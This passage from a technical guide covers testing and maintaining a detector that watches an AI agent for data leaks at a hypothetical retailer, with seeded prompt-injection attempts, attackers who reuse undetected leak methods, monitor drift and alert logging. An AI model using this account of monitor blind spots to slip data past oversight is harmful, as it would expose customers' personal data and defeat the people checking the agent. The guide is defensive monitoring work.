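Reviewers see only the calls that the detector flags, so their records can look better while protection gets worse. Suppose the retailer raises its threshold for holds from 0.95 to 0.99. False alarms fall from 15 to three a day and real alerts from 6.2 to four, so precision rises from 29% to 57%. But missed leaks rise from 3.8 to six a day, and none of them appears in the reviewers' records.

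Retraining the detector on the reviewers' decisions has the same weakness, because reviewers can correct false alarms but can't label leaks they never saw. The Hacker News (2026) describes a similar problem in security teams, where threats behind low-severity alerts go undetected because nobody investigates those alerts.

An employee could read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged calls, find no leak, and still not know whether the detector catches any attacks. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.1% of unflagged calls could still be leaks, or about 30 a day. The retailer assumes only ten attacks a day in total, so the detector could be missing all of them. If it were, a sample of 3,000 calls would contain one leak on average, and there would be a 37% chance of finding none.

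A bigger sample would take too long to read. With 3.8 missed leaks among about 30,000 calls a day, the employee would have to read about 79,000 calls to find ten. At a minute each, that would take about 1,300 hours, and ten misses would still give only a rough estimate of recall.

A targeted sample is more useful. In the earlier example, 1,000 calls a day went to unfamiliar addresses, and these included eight of the ten daily attempts. If the detector catches 85% of those eight, reading every unflagged call to unfamiliar addresses for three days should find three or four misses. But this method finds only leaks that go where the retailer expects them to.

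Random review can measure over-sharing, which is more common. If the agent sends too much data in 300 calls a day and the detector misses half of them, a sample of 3,000 unflagged calls should contain about 15 of the missed ones.

### Seeding test attempts

To measure recall for attacks, the retailer has to make attempts of its own in the live system.

1. Engineers add invented customers to the database and set up outside mailboxes that the retailer owns, so a successful leak harms nobody. They leave these customers off the list of canary records, which would make detection too easy.
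2. At random times, they open sessions that look ordinary. In some, an engineer impersonates an invented customer. In others, the agent reads a test tracking page with a planted note.
3. The agent writes the outbound calls itself. Reviewers don't know which sessions are tests, and nothing in the text marks them.
4. For each attempt, the engineers record whether the agent made the call, whether the detector flagged it and whether the reviewer stopped it.

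If the agent refuses an instruction, the attempt doesn't test the detector and shouldn't count towards its recall. Five seeded calls a day would add about three alerts, bringing the daily total to the 24 the reviewer has time for. After 40 days, the retailer would have 200 seeded calls, enough to measure recall on new data with the same margin of error as the earlier test.

The tests also measure how often the reviewer misses a leak. If the detector flags 124 of the 200 calls (62%) and she releases 37 of those, she misses 30%, well above the 15% at which blocking becomes cheaper. Together, the detector and the reviewer would stop only 87 of the 200 leaks, about 44%.

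Seeded tests overstate recall against an attacker who adapts. Suppose the engineers test five methods of leaking data equally often, and the detector catches 95%, 90%, 80%, 45% and 0% of the attempts. Average recall is 62%, but an attacker who tries all five will keep using the one the detector never catches. The attacker may also use a method the engineers never thought of.

Artificial leak attempts can be too easy to detect, even without an adaptive attacker. Anthropic's auto mode classifier missed real cases at about three times the rate it missed artificial leaks. The comparison isn't exact, because the real cases included other dangerous actions, such as deleting files. The real cases also leave out anything nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

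The retailer should keep some attack methods secret from the engineers who tune the detector, and rerun old attacks after every change. When Apollo Research retested the strengthened classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never received, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

### Signs of drift

Drift is a change in traffic, tools or models that makes old measurements unreliable. Recalibrating means repeating the threshold-setting procedure on new recordings.

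| Sign | Example at the retailer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The agent can now send text messages | Check that the detector receives the calls, then recalibrate for them |
| A changed output format | The courier's page now returns labelled fields instead of sentences | Recalibrate every detector that reads the page |
| A model update | A supplier replaces the language model behind the agent or the monitor | Recalibrate and repeat the seeded tests |
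| One rule's share of alerts jumps | The card-number rule goes from two alerts a day to 12 | Read the alerts before changing anything |

Agents can gain new tools quickly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Express Computer's *Downstream AI data violations more than double* reports that the number of people using remote MCP servers rose by 250% in ten weeks, according to data from the security vendor Netskope. Some agents can also discover tools while they work, without an engineer adding each one.

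Software can't always recognise what a new tool does. Yan had a language model classify 100 unfamiliar tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. The model agreed with human labels on the main action for 90% of the tools and on the full set of actions for 69%. The test deliberately included difficult tools, but even one outbound tool labelled as harmless could leave a whole channel unchecked, so an employee should decide whether each new tool is outbound before the agent can use it. Trace detectors need particular care because unfamiliar tool names alone can make them fail.

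Liu found that a new output format can greatly change a detector's false-alarm rate, and Leong found the same for a new model behind the agent. After either change, the retailer should go back from blocking to holding until it has recalibrated the detector.

When one rule's alerts jump, the retailer should recalibrate if harmless calls of many kinds now score higher. If the cause is a new series of order numbers that happens to pass the card-number checksum, a narrow exception fixes the problem. If the alerts are real attacks, raising the threshold would hide them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how exceptions tend to accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules, so the retailer should also check for expired ones.

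Problems show up slowly in the number of alerts. If false alarms rise by 10%, from 15 to 16.5 a day, the retailer would need almost three months to distinguish the rise clearly from chance. It should also count calls scoring above 0.5, of which it expects about 1,200 a day. A 10% rise there would add 120 calls a day, over three times the typical daily variation of about 35, so it would stand out within a day or so. Comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks avoids mistaking a busy Monday for drift. A sudden fall matters too, because it may mean the detector is receiving empty text.

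### Blocked attempts and completed leaks

The retailer should report blocked attempts separately from completed leaks, because they need different responses. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has a rule for each. *Data exfiltration attempts* describes an alert for repeated blocked attempts within a short time. The alert's severity is low unless the attempts involved indirect prompt injection. In that case it is medium, and staff should find the text that contained the planted instructions. *Data exfiltration successful* covers attempts that were not blocked. Their severity is critical if they include personal data or credentials, and high otherwise. After a leak, staff should turn on blocking, find out whose data got out, notify those people and check whether the law requires a report.

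Datadog calls events "confirmed security incidents" if the detector flagged them and the system didn't block them, without checking anything else. If the retailer logged calls scoring 0.70 or more, that definition would produce about 450 false incidents a day. An employee should confirm a leak before the retailer counts it as one. An email that bounces isn't a completed leak, but a held email that a reviewer wrongly releases is one, even though the detector worked.

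The retailer should also group events by session. If a hijacked agent makes four blocked attempts and succeeds on the fifth, counting each attempt separately would show that the detector stopped 80% of them, even though the attacker got the data.

Even basic reporting is uncommon. Only 29% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey could routinely produce a 30-day report of sensitive data sent to generative AI tools.

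### Personal data in the detector's logs

A detector that saves the text it flags creates another copy of the personal data it is meant to protect. If the retailer logs every call scoring 0.70 or more, it saves about 460 calls a day, or nearly 14,000 in 30 days. Almost all of these are harmless emails to customers. More employees may have access to the log than to the customer database.

The alert itself needs little of this data. Datadog's severity rule uses only the category, such as personal data or credentials. But Datadog also instructs staff to read the flagged requests and answers, so deleting all the text immediately would make it hard to determine what leaked.

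The alert can include the category, score, rule and session number, and a link to the full text in the restricted storage that already holds the retailer's recorded sessions. Only reviewers should be able to open the link, and the system should record each time they do. The retailer could delete the text of false alarms after 30 days and keep the text of confirmed leaks for as long as it needs to notify customers and investigate.

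Engineers can store a hash of each address, which is a code calculated from it, to see whether the same address appears in several alerts. An ordinary hash does little to protect a phone number, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. The calculation should therefore include a secret key that the retailer stores elsewhere.

If an outside supplier runs the language-model judge or stores the alerts, every email sent to that supplier is another disclosure of personal data, and the retailer should check it against its table of permitted flows. Engineers can test the masking by searching the alert log for the addresses of the invented customers from the seeded tests. If any appear in full, the masking isn't working.
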